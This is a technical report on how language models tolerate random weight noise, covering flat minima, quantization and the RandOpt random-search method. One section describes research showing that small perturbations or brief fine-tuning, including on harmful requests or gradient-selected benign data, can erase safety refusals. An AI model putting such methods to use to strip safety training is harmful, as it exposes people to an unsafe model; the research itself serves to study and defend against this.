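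For language models, the size of λ is uncertain. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) estimated it for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. The method moves the weights around near the trained point, using a mix of gradient steps and noise, and measures how much the loss rises on average. The estimates were in the hundreds, whereas an ordinary bowl with 6.9 billion dimensions would have a λ of 3.45 billion.

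Urdshals and colleagues themselves call these values unrealistic. The method is accurate for deep linear networks, whose true coefficients are known, but for large language models its estimates depend on settings that nobody fully understands. The estimates may be more useful for comparing versions of the same model. Over long stretches of training, the number of rounding levels needed to keep a model's loss nearly unchanged rose almost linearly with the estimated λ.

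In Pythia 31M, however, Scherlis and Belrose found that the volume grew with the allowed divergence with an exponent of about n/2, as it would for an ordinary bowl. They suspect this is because they measured divergence instead of loss, or because the starting distribution cuts off the flat directions. The theory allows λ to be far below half the number of weights, but these measurements do not show how far below it is in a language model.

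### Rare but dense clusters

Training may find unusually robust weights because it does not pick at random among the weights that work. Statistical physicists have studied this possibility in the binary perceptron, a one-layer classifier whose weights can only be +1 or −1. The task is to find weights that classify a list of random patterns correctly. Typical solutions have no others close by. In 2015, Carlo Baldassi and four colleagues described rare, dense clusters of solutions that simple learning algorithms can reach (cited in *Binary perceptron computational gap*, 2025). Abbe, Li and Sly later proved that efficient algorithms can find such a cluster when there are few enough patterns per weight (cited in *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks*, 2023).

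Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues (2021), in *Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks*, relate the clusters to the margin, or how far each pattern is from being misclassified. High-margin solutions are isolated from one another but gather in the same regions, where solutions with smaller margins connect them. Intuitively, a pattern far from the boundary can stay correctly classified when the weights change, much as a token with a clear lead in the logits stays on top.

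These results complicate the volume hypothesis, the idea that training reaches different low-loss regions roughly in proportion to their volume. In the binary perceptron, the dense clusters contain only a small minority of the solutions, so an algorithm that reliably ends up in them isn't sampling solutions uniformly. Scherlis and Belrose think the strongest form of the hypothesis is likely false for real networks. They favour a weaker form that compares whole basins, and call their results broadly consistent with it.

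The perceptron results are at best an analogy for language models, which have many layers, continuous weights and training text full of structure. "Nearby" in the perceptron means a few weights have flipped, whereas a random perturbation changes every weight slightly. The theory therefore doesn't predict what noise scale a language model can withstand. The perceptron also has only one task, so the results can't explain why a change might help one ability and harm another.

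### The rescaling objection

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used the rescaling symmetry to argue that common measures of flatness are arbitrary. In a network with two layers of weights and a rectifier between them, multiplying the first layer by α and dividing the second by α divides the curvature by α² in the first layer and multiplies it by α² in the second. Almost any minimum can therefore be made arbitrarily sharp without changing the function the network computes.

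They also prove that every minimum of such a network lies in a connected region of infinite volume where the loss stays within ε of its value at the minimum. When the layers have the same number of weights, rescaling a small box of good settings produces another box with the same volume. Repeating this gives infinitely many boxes that don't overlap, so all minima are equally flat by this measure.

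Dinh and colleagues criticised the claim that flat minima do better on new data. A badly rescaled network is more fragile at the same σ, so their argument does not undermine measurements of how a particular set of weights responds to noise. But it means that the function a network computes cannot explain its tolerance to noise, since two networks can compute the same function and differ enormously in that tolerance.

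An explanation must therefore also cover why training leaves the weights at a favourable scale. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, may be part of the reason. When one layer is scaled up and the other is scaled down to compensate, the sum of squared weights across both is smallest when each layer contributes equally, so weight decay discourages extreme imbalances.

One reply to the objection is to make the noise on each weight proportional to that weight's size, so that the rescaling has no effect on the result. When Urdshals and colleagues did this, versions of a model with a higher estimated λ mostly tolerated less noise. The relationship was less clear with the same σ for every weight, as in the random perturbations discussed here, probably because the weights change in size during training. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) cautions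 that other rescalings, such as those applied neuron by neuron, can still change flatness measures, and describes the general problem as unsolved.

Miyagawa instead treats all equivalent settings as a single point and measures flatness in the space of these points. He proves that this flatness limits how sharply the output changes with the input, on average over the training examples. The proof assumes that the network fits its training data exactly, but language models do not. The method also still requires choosing how to measure distance in the new space.

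The learning coefficient, λ, also avoids the problem. Lau and colleagues prove that no smooth, reversible change of variables alters λ, because such a change scales the volume by a bounded factor and does not affect the exponent. For the same reason, the damage from noise of a given size cannot be predicted from λ alone. With the loss (ab)², for example, λ is ½ both at a = 1, b = 0 and at a = 10, b = 0, but noise with σ = 0.1 does about a hundred times as much damage at the second point (own calculation).

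### Why volume does not explain the gains

A wide region of nearly constant loss would explain why a network still works after noise is added to its weights, but not why its scores on particular tasks go up. Gan and Isola point out that the pretraining loss averages over many tasks, so the slopes of the individual task losses can cancel. Suppose that moving the weights a distance x changes the loss on one task to 1 + x and on another to 1 − x. The average stays at 1, but every move helps one task and harms the other. This shows that a task can improve even where the average loss is constant, but not how large or common such gains will be.

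A flat region also doesn't guarantee that random changes can improve a network. In a small experiment with one-dimensional signals, Gan and Isola trained a network only on straight lines. It already predicted lines almost perfectly, and random changes could not improve those predictions.

The trend during training is also hard to explain by volume alone. The estimated volume around Pythia 31M shrinks as training goes on, and the estimated learning coefficient rises in most Pythia models. Both changes suggest that trained models have less room around them, yet Gan and Isola found useful perturbations around well-pretrained models but not around untrained ones.

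The comparison is imperfect because Scherlis and Belrose measure the volume of weight space where networks behave like the original. A perturbed copy that solved many more problems could behave too differently to count, so their volume could leave out the improved networks that researchers would be searching for.

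## How much noise language models withstand

Researchers can directly measure how far a model's weights can move in a random direction before the model fails. They add noise to the weights, test the model again, and repeat with more noise.

### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested how random changes to the weights affect safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. They used four chat models with seven or eight billion weights: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. They moved each model's weights step by step in a random direction, and at each step gave the model 80 harmful requests from a test set called AdvBench. They counted a response as unsafe if it contained no refusal phrase. The models kept refusing while the weights were close to their original values, but the refusals stopped almost at once beyond a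 certain distance. Peng and colleagues called the region where the models kept refusing a "safety basin".

The researchers scaled the noise in each layer to the size of that layer's weights, so a distance of 0.25 means noise a quarter as large as the weights. At that distance in one direction, Llama 2 could still work out that a firm spending $8,000 and then half as much had spent $12,000, but it also began a tutorial on creating computer viruses. At the same distance in the opposite direction, it refused to write the tutorial and failed to do the sum. At 0.5, it produced gibberish in both directions. A model can therefore lose its safety behaviour while it is still fluent, and noise in opposite directions can have different effects.

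Other abilities seemed to behave differently. Llama 2's scores on three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, changed gradually with distance from the original weights. In two of the subjects, the model did as well or slightly better a short distance away. Peng and colleagues concluded that the basin shape was unique to safety.

### Flat scores and steep edges

Chen and colleagues found basins for other abilities too. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and a Mistral model with 8 billion weights, using MMLU for general knowledge, GSM8K for mathematics, HumanEval for programming and AdvBench for safety. Unlike Peng and colleagues, they used the same noise scale for every weight.

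In Qwen2.5 7B, the safety score stayed at a perfect 1 up to σ = 0.001. The mathematics score stayed at 0.84 and the general knowledge score at 0.76 up to σ = 0.0015. The programming score changed as follows, with step lengths calculated for this report using 7 billion weights.

| Noise scale σ | Length of the step | Programming score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.001 | 84 | 0.89 |
| 0.002 | 167 | 0.86 |
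| 0.003 | 251 | 0.80 |
| 0.004 | 335 | 0.74 |
| 0.005 | 418 | 0.45 |
| 0.006 | 502 | 0 |

HumanEval has 164 problems, so the first small changes in score amount to two to five problems (own calculation). The decline from 0.86 to 0.74 is larger and happens well before the collapse. Chen and colleagues describe scores inside the basin as literally unchanged, but the programming score stays unchanged over only a small part of the distance to the edge. Gan and Isola counted improvements at σ = 0.005, where this model's programming score had already halved.

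The width of the basin varies with the ability and the model. Programming had a narrower basin than general knowledge in Llama and Qwen, while safety was unusually fragile in Mistral. Chen and colleagues also tested three models that accept images, and found that reading text in a picture withstood more noise than reasoning about charts. They suggest these differences arise because pretraining creates a wide basin for basic abilities and later training creates narrower ones near it. But all the models compared had already been through post-training, so the experiments don't show which stage created which basin.

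Larger models withstood much more noise. Among six Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with 0.5 billion weights, had no clear flat region, and its scores changed smoothly. The basin of the 32-billion-weight model was nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion-weight model. With twice the noise scale, a random step in the larger model is about four times as long as one in the smaller model, because it also changes more weights (own calculation). Peng and colleagues also found a wider safety basin in the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 than in the 7-billion-weight version.

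The plots exaggerate the contrast somewhat because Chen and colleagues scaled every curve to the same height, from its best score to its worst. A small model's scores span a smaller range, so the same fluctuation of one or two points takes up more of its plot.

### Why a score can stay flat while the likelihood changes

Chen and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Peng and colleagues to a difference in scoring. They say the earlier tests of knowledge measured likelihood, which changes smoothly, while their own tests graded finished answers.

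Their measurements on a small 127-million-weight model they trained themselves illustrate the smooth case. Its loss on ordinary text was 3.05 without noise and rose to 3.07 at σ = 0.005, 3.13 at 0.01, 3.68 at 0.02 and 6.08 at 0.03, with no sharp threshold. The early rise is roughly proportional to σ², as the quadratic expansion predicts. Extending that pattern from σ = 0.01 would give rises of 0.32 at σ = 0.02 and 0.72 at σ = 0.03. The measured rises were 0.63 and 3.03 (own calculations), so the expansion fails well before the model becomes useless.

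A smooth change in the logits can still make the score collapse suddenly. In an invented example, a correct answer depends on 20 tokens, each with a logit 3 higher than the runner-up's. Noise shifts each of these leads by an independent random amount with standard deviation s, which is proportional to σ. The answer stays correct only if all 20 leads stay positive.

| Typical shift s | Chance that one token changes | Chance that the answer survives |
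|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1 in a billion | almost 100% |
| 1 | 0.13% | 97% |
| 1.5 | 2.3% | 63% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 25% |
| 3 | 16% | 3% |

Doubling the noise from 0.5 to 1 barely affects the score, but doubling it again to 2 ruins most answers. The score falls more steeply when more tokens must be correct. This simple model also suggests why more capable models might have wider basins, since it takes more noise to overturn a larger lead.

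Real answers can tolerate more noise, because a changed token need not spoil the result. Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 7B for a plan to hack into a government database, then repeated the request with nine perturbed copies. Every copy refused, but the wording varied, so they doubt that thresholds alone explain the basin. But part of the stability could come from the grading. Safety tests give every refusal the same mark, as mathematics tests do for every route to the right number, so many changes in the text cannot affect the score.

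### What a few random directions can establish

Chen and colleagues plotted each basin along only one of infinitely many possible directions, chosen at random, but they report that other random directions gave nearly identical curves. Peng and colleagues found that the average over three directions was close to the average over eight.

The Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard statistical method, can make this more precise. A random direction counts as a success if moving along it at a given noise scale does not lower the score. Each random draw has the same unknown chance of success, and the bound uses the number of successes to set a lower limit on that chance. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 59% after 10 successes in 10 draws and about 95% after 100 in 100 (own calculations). The limit does not depend on the number of weights, just as the error of an opinion poll depends on how many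 people answer it and hardly at all on the size of the country.

Chen and colleagues applied the test to the safety score of Qwen2.5 7B, using 100,000 samples. They report that more than 90% of directions were harmless at σ = 0.01 and more than 65% at σ = 0.02. These noise scales conflict with their other results, in which the safety score stayed constant only up to 0.001 and the programming score reached zero at 0.006. They also give the noise scale for a related result as 0.003 in one place and 0.03 in another. A misplaced decimal point is a plausible explanation, because dividing the test's noise scales by ten would remove both conflicts. The 90% figure would then apply at σ = 0.001.

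The test supports a claim about most directions for one model on one benchmark. It cannot rule out rare directions that do great harm.

### The worst direction and the directions of fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues used optimisation to find a direction in which changing the weights ruins the model. Every score had already collapsed at the shortest distance they plotted along that direction, so the experiment does not show how small a change is enough to ruin the model.

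Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, usually falls between the random and the worst case. Chen and colleagues subtracted the original weights of Qwen2.5 7B from those of a fine-tuned version, stretched the difference to the length of a random step, and tested the model along that line. They compared three kinds of training:

- The developers' own further training, which produced a version for very long texts, gave a basin much like the random one.
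- One pass through Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and responses, gave a narrower basin with steeper sides.
- Ten steps of training on harmful requests gave a very narrow basin for safety, while mathematics, programming and general knowledge held up.

The distances are more surprising than the shapes of the basins. The table compares changes to Qwen2.5 7B. The first length was calculated for this report, and the others come from Chen and colleagues.

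| Change to the weights | Length |
|---|---|
| Random noise with σ = 0.001 | 84 |
| Further training for very long texts | 152 |
| All post-training between the base and instruction-tuned versions | 26 |
| Alpaca, at the higher of two learning rates | 3.1 |
| Training on AdvBench | 0.07 |

All of the model's post-training moved its weights less than a third as far as a random step that leaves its scores almost unchanged, so length alone is a poor predictor of what a change will do. Chen and colleagues conclude that common fine-tuning stays inside the random basin, whose radius they put at 251. But one of their own examples, a model that DeepSeek trained from Qwen2.5 Math 7B, ended up 359 units from its starting point and is still useful.

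They also derive a guarantee that covers every direction. Suppose a model with noise σ has an average score of p, on a scale from 0 to 1. After any change of length D to its weights, the average score with the same noise is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

where Φ is the normal probability used earlier and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The reason is that noise around the old weights and noise around the new ones form two overlapping clouds. If the clouds overlap almost completely, their average scores must be similar. But each cloud is only about σ wide in any one direction, so a small move is enough to separate them. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guaranteed score is 0.61 after a move of 0.003 units and 0.02 after a move of 0.01 (own calculations). Even the shortest fine-tuning run in the table goes far beyond this range. The guarantee has to allow for the worst direction, which is why it is so much weaker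 than what happens in practice.

### Why harmless training can still damage safety

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer and colleagues consider what would happen if fine-tuning moved the weights at random. Almost none of a random step would lie along the small group of sensitive directions, so safety should survive. They cite an experiment in which removing a chosen 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety behaviour, while removing a random 3% made almost no difference.

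Their measurements support the idea of a small group of sensitive directions. They used 100 safe responses to estimate how strongly changes in each direction would affect a model's output, and found that a few directions dominated. The method accounts for part of this pattern, because if each response contributes one gradient, the estimate can contain at most 100 sensitive directions, however many there really are (own calculation).

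Fine-tuning affected safety differently from a random step, and its effect depended on the training data. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models and had another model rate the harmfulness of their responses from 1 to 5. Llama 3.2 3B started at 1.11. Updating all its weights raised the score to 1.38 with 100 mathematics problems, 1.76 with 100 random Alpaca examples, 3.70 with 100 Alpaca examples selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful data, and 4.51 with openly harmful examples. Peng and colleagues found that training Llama 2 on just ten harmful examples increased the share of harmful requests it answered from 0.2% to 85.2%. The model stayed safe when they trained it on 100 harmful examples mixed with 100 safe ones.

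In two of Springer and colleagues' fine-tuning runs on Llama, the harmfulness rating fell slightly, to 1.10, although they write that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful. Both runs used LoRA, a method that restricts training to a small set of adjustments.

Their explanation for damage from harmless data relies on curvature. If g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and H is its Hessian, then after a short training time t the weights have moved by about

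−tg + ½t²Hg

If the gradient g has no component in the sensitive directions, the first term does no harm. But the gradient changes direction as the weights move, so Hg may still have a component in those directions. The distance travelled in them then grows as t². Damage grows as the square of that distance, or t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

The fourth-power law follows mathematically from its assumptions, one of which is that Hg has a sizeable component in the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues did not measure this component, because the calculation takes too much compute for large models, nor did they test the law experimentally. They found that the measured overlap between a fine-tuning change and the sensitive directions usually separated harmful datasets from harmless ones when training updated all the weights. It did not for the 100 selected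 Alpaca examples or for LoRA.

### Single weights and sensitive layers

A harmful direction can involve only one weight. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that removing a single weight, which they call a "super weight", can destroy a model's ability to produce text. Perplexity rose about a thousandfold, and accuracy on standard tests fell to chance.

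A random perturbation also changes every super weight, but only slightly. Suppose a super weight has a value of 1 (an invented number). Removing it moves the model a distance of 1 along a single axis, while noise with σ = 0.001 typically changes it by about 0.001. The noise on that weight would have to be 1,000 standard deviations from the mean to do what removal does (own calculations). A model can therefore have super weights and still have a wide random basin.

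Whole layers may also differ in how much noise they tolerate. A random perturbation adds noise of the same scale throughout the network, but some parts have larger weights than others. In a hypothetical network with weights around 1 in one part and 0.02 in another, noise with σ = 0.005 would typically change the first by about 0.5% and the second by about 25%. The parts also differ in how strongly they amplify an error on its way to the output.

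*Modular Norm RandOpt* (Yoshihara and Hamade, 2026) changed Gan and Isola's method to account for this. It scaled the noise in most weight matrices by the most it could stretch an input, and used other measures for other kinds of weights. It also estimated how much each part of a layer amplifies small changes, and used the estimates to raise or lower the noise by up to a factor of two.

On the Countdown puzzle, the full method reached 37.8% accuracy with a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model. Measuring the noise by its total size lowered accuracy to 34.4%. Leaving out the adjustment for sensitivity lowered it to 36.9%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. How noise is distributed across a network evidently matters for this kind of search. But the scores come from groups of selected copies that vote on answers, so they do not measure how much noise each layer can withstand.

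More direct evidence comes from quantization. In the formula from Malinovskii and colleagues, a layer with a larger constant tolerates less error.

### Rounding compared with random noise

Quantization is the most familiar case of a model still working after nearly all its weights change. People who run language models on their own computers often store each weight with 4 bits, which allows only 16 different values in each block of weights.

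If the allowed values are a distance s apart, the rounding error lies between −s/2 and s/2. If it is spread evenly, its standard deviation is s/√12. For a hypothetical block of weights between −0.06 and 0.06, the standard deviation is about 0.00014 with 8 bits, 0.0023 with 4 bits, 0.0049 with 3 bits and 0.012 with 2 bits (own calculations). These errors are of the same order as the noise scales that Chen and colleagues tested. The damage also follows a similar pattern, and the simple formula fails below 3 bits.

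The comparison is limited because rounding error differs from Gaussian noise in several ways. Rounding error has a maximum of about 1.7 times its standard deviation, whereas the largest of 7 billion Gaussian draws is likely to be more than six standard deviations from zero (own calculations). It also depends entirely on the weights, so rounding the same model in the same way always gives the same result. Many quantization methods use this by choosing the rounding so that errors in different weights partly cancel in the layer's output, whereas random noise is added without any such adjustment.

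Unusually large weights can increase rounding error, but they don't affect the size of Gaussian noise with a fixed σ. If one weight in the block were 1, evenly spaced levels would have to cover the range from −1 to 1, and the error in all the other weights would become about 17 times as large (own calculation). Some methods therefore store such weights separately.

### Model size and the length of pretraining

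Larger models withstand more noise, but longer pretraining can have the opposite effect. The evidence comes from Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. (Its first author is Jacob Springer, while Max Springer led the work on alignment collapse.)

Researchers trained models with 15 to 90 million weights on between 4 and 128 billion tokens of web text. They did a separate, complete training run for each amount of text, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end. They then added Gaussian noise to the weights, scaling it in each part of the network to the spread of that part's weights before training. For any fixed amount of noise, the rise in perplexity grew steadily with the number of pretraining tokens.

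At first, extra pretraining also improves the perturbed copy, because the original model improves faster than its sensitivity to noise grows. Past a certain point, the growing sensitivity outweighs the improvement, and further training makes the perturbed copy worse. This point came earlier with more noise.

Jacob Springer and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple network that multiplies two n × n matrices and learns the features of its data one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength a lowers the loss by a². It also requires larger weights, which amplify the noise and add about 2nσ²a to the loss. With n = 100 and σ = 0.05, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 4, while the amplified noise adds about 1. Learning a later feature of strength 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.01, while the noise adds about 0.05, so a network exposed to this noise would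 do better without that feature (own calculations). Language models are much more complicated, but the example shows how training can make a network both better and more fragile.

Chen and colleagues report the opposite trend. In their 127-million-weight model, the basin widened throughout pretraining, and they suggest that training for longer than usual might make models more robust. They used about 160 tokens per weight, while Jacob Springer and colleagues' main results, for a 30-million-weight model, run from about 130 to 4,300 tokens per weight (own calculations), so the basin could widen early in training and narrow later. Chen and colleagues also compared snapshots from one run, during which the size of the training steps was still changing, and this could have affected the width.

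Neither result contradicts the finding that larger models are more robust, because model size and length of training are different variables, though their effects may be hard to separate in practice. If all the Qwen2.5 models were trained on the same amount of text, the smallest had 64 times as many training tokens per weight as the 32-billion-weight model (own calculation). This longer training relative to its size could partly explain its narrow basin.

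Results from fine-tuning larger models fit this possibility. Jacob Springer and colleagues took snapshots of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, at different points in its pretraining and gave each the same kind of instruction training. The snapshot taken after 3 trillion tokens ended up as much as 3% worse at following instructions than the one taken after 2.3 trillion, although it had been better before the instruction training. The decline appeared beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per weight. OLMo-7B, with about 7 billion weights, showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. It would need about 17 trillion to reach the same ratio (own calculation).

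Some models are already close to that ratio. Llama 3 8B was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight (own calculation). Chen and colleagues found clear basins in its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, so even very long pretraining doesn't necessarily remove them.

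## How often random noise improves a task score

Noise that leaves a model's abilities intact can still slightly raise or lower its task scores. Gan and Isola counted how often it raises them.

### Solution density

For a task score s and a margin m, Gan and Isola define solution density as

δ(m) = P[s(θ + σε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

where P is the probability over random draws of the noise ε. When m is zero, copies that only tie with the original count too.

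One test used 500 copies of each Qwen2.5 model, with random noise of σ = 0.005 added to the weights. The share of copies that matched or beat the original rose with model size, from 0% to 64% on GSM8K and from 8% to 60% on Countdown.

Ties probably account for only a small part of the 64%. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions. If the copies' scores vary by about 1 percentage point, or 13 questions, around the original's score, about 3% of the copies will tie exactly with the original (own calculation). The 8% for the smallest model on Countdown means little, because that model solves fewer than 1% of the puzzles before noise is added.

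If a task score changed linearly with the weights, half of all random steps would improve it. Slightly more than half improved the largest model's scores, but far fewer than half improved the smallest model's score on GSM8K.

Some of the increase with model size may come from using the same σ for every model. Larger models tolerate more noise, so σ = 0.005 disrupts them less than it disrupts small models. In the earlier formula for the chance of improvement, a share of 1 in 500 corresponds to a ratio σTr(H)/‖g‖ of about 5.8. Reducing σ to 0.001 would lower the ratio to about 1.2, and 28% of perturbations would help (own calculation). The formula is probably inaccurate for a small model at σ = 0.005, but it illustrates how strongly the share can depend on σ.

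Later searches with less noise found better copies of the smallest model. *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Yang and Kasneci, 2026) reports that the best copy from a random search solved 4.8% of Countdown puzzles, compared with 0.1% for the original. On GSM8K, it scored 44.8%, compared with 39.9%. A model can therefore have better weights nearby even when the density at σ = 0.005 is zero.

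How often a random change improves a score also depends on the kind of change. *Self-WSP* (2026) tested 352 random edits per dataset, each changing only part of a model, for example by setting some weights to zero or multiplying them by a constant. Almost every kind of edit lowered the score on average, although a few individual edits raised it.

### Why 64% may not mean that noise helps

The original model's score also depends partly on luck. On a fixed set of questions, some of its answers are close calls that a tiny change to the weights could reverse. Nearly every noisy copy will look worse if the original happened to get most of these right, and better if it got most of them wrong.

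Suppose noise made no real difference, so that the original and its 500 noisy copies were equally good. The original would then be equally likely to rank anywhere among the 501 models, and there would be a 36% chance that at least 64% of the copies beat it (own calculation). Testing thousands more copies wouldn't remove this uncertainty, because they would all be compared with the same original, whose score may be high or low by chance.

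By the same reasoning, if noise made no difference, the chance that all 500 copies of the smallest model would do worse than the original on GSM8K would be about 1 in 500 (own calculation). The GSM8K results are therefore clear evidence that σ = 0.005 harms the smallest model, but much weaker evidence that it helps the largest.

Large gains are stronger evidence of real improvement than small ones. Suppose a fifth of the GSM8K questions are coin tosses for both the original model and its copies. The difference in score between two equally good models would have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, so a gain of 5 points would almost never happen by luck (own calculation). Gains that large also became more common as models grew, which is better evidence than the 64%.

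Gan and Isola describe large models as being in a "valley" of accuracy, where nearby weights are more accurate, and small models as being on a local peak, where nearby weights are less accurate. They suggest this might partly explain why training with random or otherwise spurious rewards sometimes improves a model. If most changes to the weights help, a training step in an arbitrary direction may help too.

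### How RandOpt works

RandOpt turns these random improvements into a training method. It has four steps:

1. Draw N random perturbations, each with a noise scale from a short list.
2. Score every perturbed copy on the same small set of examples.
3. Keep the K copies with the highest scores.
4. For each new question, let all K copies answer, and return the most common answer.

In their main experiments, Gan and Isola used N = 5,000, K = 50, noise scales of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, and 200 training examples per task. A computer can regenerate the noise from its random seed, so storing a perturbation takes only a seed and a noise scale, whatever the model's size.

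The method uses no gradients, and the copies can run in parallel. On a cluster of 200 Nvidia GH200 chips, a search with 2,000 copies of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, took 3.2 minutes. The search reached 70% on Countdown, compared with about 65% for the original model.

### Comparison with standard post-training

Gan and Isola compared RandOpt with evolution strategies (ES) and with PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning methods. PPO and GRPO sample answers from the model, reward the correct ones, and use gradients to make such answers more likely.

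The tests covered six models and seven tasks. Besides GSM8K and Countdown, the tasks were competition mathematics (MATH-500 and OlympiadBench), short Python programs (MBPP), putting the sentences of a story in order (ROCStories), and sorting chemical reactions into ten classes (USPTO). The table gives percentage scores for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. RandOpt and the method in the last column take a vote over 50 answers, while the others give a single answer.

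| Task | Original | PPO | GRPO | ES | RandOpt | ES with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 85.0 | 75.6 |
| GSM8K | 82.9 | 88.4 | 87.0 | 87.2 | 89.5 | 90.2 |
| MATH-500 | 60.6 | 63.1 | 63.5 | 69.9 | 73.7 | 62.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.7 | 28.0 | 27.9 | 33.1 | 35.4 | 44.7 |
| MBPP | 65.9 | 67.7 | 70.8 | 72.0 | 75.1 | 72.5 |
| ROCStories | 64.0 | 64.7 | 65.8 | 65.7 | 64.5 | 66.0 |
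| USPTO | 27.2 | 40.2 | 51.0 | 45.2 | 43.0 | 46.3 |

RandOpt beat the single-answer versions of PPO, GRPO and ES in 26 of the 42 combinations of model and task. But when ES also got 50 votes, it beat RandOpt in 26, lost in 15 and tied in one (own counts). Much of RandOpt's advantage therefore comes from comparing 50 answers with one. Gan and Isola acknowledge that the single-answer comparison puts the other methods at a disadvantage, but note that people normally use those methods with a single answer.

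RandOpt did worst with the base version of OLMo-3-7B, the only one of the six models without instruction tuning. RandOpt still improved on the original model in every task, but it beat all three competing methods only on Countdown. So although RandOpt searches around "pretrained" weights, its strongest results come from models that had already been post-trained.

The comparison is meant to use equal training compute for every method, but the match is only rough. Gan and Isola's formula and settings imply that PPO used about half as much compute as RandOpt. GRPO used either slightly less than RandOpt or more than six times as much, depending on whether its listed batch size counts answers or questions (own calculations).

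When PPO and GRPO were limited, like RandOpt, to a single, very large learning step, their best runs on GSM8K with the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model reached 78.0% and 83.5%, compared with 87.1% for RandOpt. Larger batches did not help.

The benchmark results have held up in a replication. Dufour and colleagues ran the released code on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and got final scores within 3.7 points of the published ones on six tasks, and 6.8 points higher on Countdown. But they found that some of the gains mean little. On USPTO, the RandOpt ensembles of all three Qwen2.5 models scored exactly 31.9%, the same score a model would get by always naming the most common class of reaction. For the 1.5-billion-weight model, that score counts as a gain of more than 25 points.

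### One copy or fifty

Most of RandOpt's gain disappears when it keeps only the best copy. Zhang and colleagues compared this version with the original across 25 model-task combinations. The table gives the average scores, including one for a merged model that combines many perturbations.

| Method | Answers per question | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 41.9 |
| RandOpt, best copy only | 1 | 43.5 |
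| PPO | 1 | 47.7 |
| GRPO | 1 | 48.8 |
| Merged model | 1 | 50.0 |
| RandOpt, 50 copies | 50 | 56.3 |

The best copy gained 1.6 points on average, while the vote gained 14.4. The gap was largest for Llama 3.1 8B on Countdown, where the original model solved 10.8% of the puzzles, the best copy 10.7%, and the vote of 50 copies 63.6%.

A vote among copies can be far more accurate than any single copy because right answers match one another more often than wrong ones do. Suppose each of 50 copies independently has an 11% chance of solving a puzzle, and no two make the same mistake. Two correct answers are enough to win the vote, and the chance of getting at least two is about 98% (own calculation). The actual gain is smaller because real copies repeat one another's mistakes and some puzzles are too hard for all of them. Still, voting can produce a large gain even if no copy is better than the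 original, which is one reason Dufour and colleagues doubt that the weights need to change at all.

Researchers disagree about how good the best single copy is. For the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues found a gain of only 0.3 points, from 58.8% to 59.1%. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, quote 67.9% from Gan and Isola's experiments, a gain of about 9 points. In their own runs, which used 1,000 copies instead of 5,000, Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues found a gain of 4.6 points. How good a copy appears evidently depends on how researchers search for it and score it.

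### The cost of fifty answers

Testing 5,000 copies on 200 examples each takes a million generated answers, but this is done only once. The vote requires 50 answers, each from a different set of weights, for every question the model is asked.

Distillation avoids this by training a single model to imitate the answers of others. Gan and Isola used the 50 best copies to generate 25,000 solutions to 500 training questions, kept the solutions to the harder questions, and fine-tuned the original model on them. This used about 2% as much compute as the search. On GSM8K, the 1.5-billion-weight model's score rose from 58.8% to 74.9%, close to the vote's 76.4%. The 3-billion-weight model's score rose from 79.8% to 84.3%, compared with 87.1% for the vote.

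The distilled model can then be the centre of a new search. In MIT's *Iterative RandOpt*, a blog post from July 2026, Gan and Isola report that four rounds of search and distillation brought a single OLMo-3-7B model to 92.9% on GSM8K. ES levelled off just below 89% with the same compute. Distillation uses gradients, though, so this result doesn't show what random search can do alone. Gan and Isola note that the distillation step is equivalent to a known form of reinforcement learning, in which solutions from the selected copies get a reward of 1 and all others get 0.

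Another way is to merge the good perturbations into one. Plain averaging works poorly because independent perturbations mostly cancel. The average of 50 perturbations is about 14% as long as a single perturbation (own calculation). When Dufour and colleagues averaged the best copies of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the averaged model scored within 2 points of the original on six of seven tasks.

Zhang and colleagues got better results from merging. They gave the most weight to perturbations that scored well and pointed in a similar direction to other high-scoring ones, rescaled the result, and accepted it only if it improved performance on examples they had not used to build it. Starting from 500 perturbations, the merged model achieved more than half the gain of the 50-copy vote, using about 15% of RandOpt's training compute. It beat RandOpt's best single copy in 24 of 25 combinations.

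### Diminishing returns from a larger search

On Countdown with the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, N, so each doubling of N raised accuracy by about the same amount. These gains shrank at the largest values of N. The best share of copies to keep also fell as N grew, because a larger search can be more selective.

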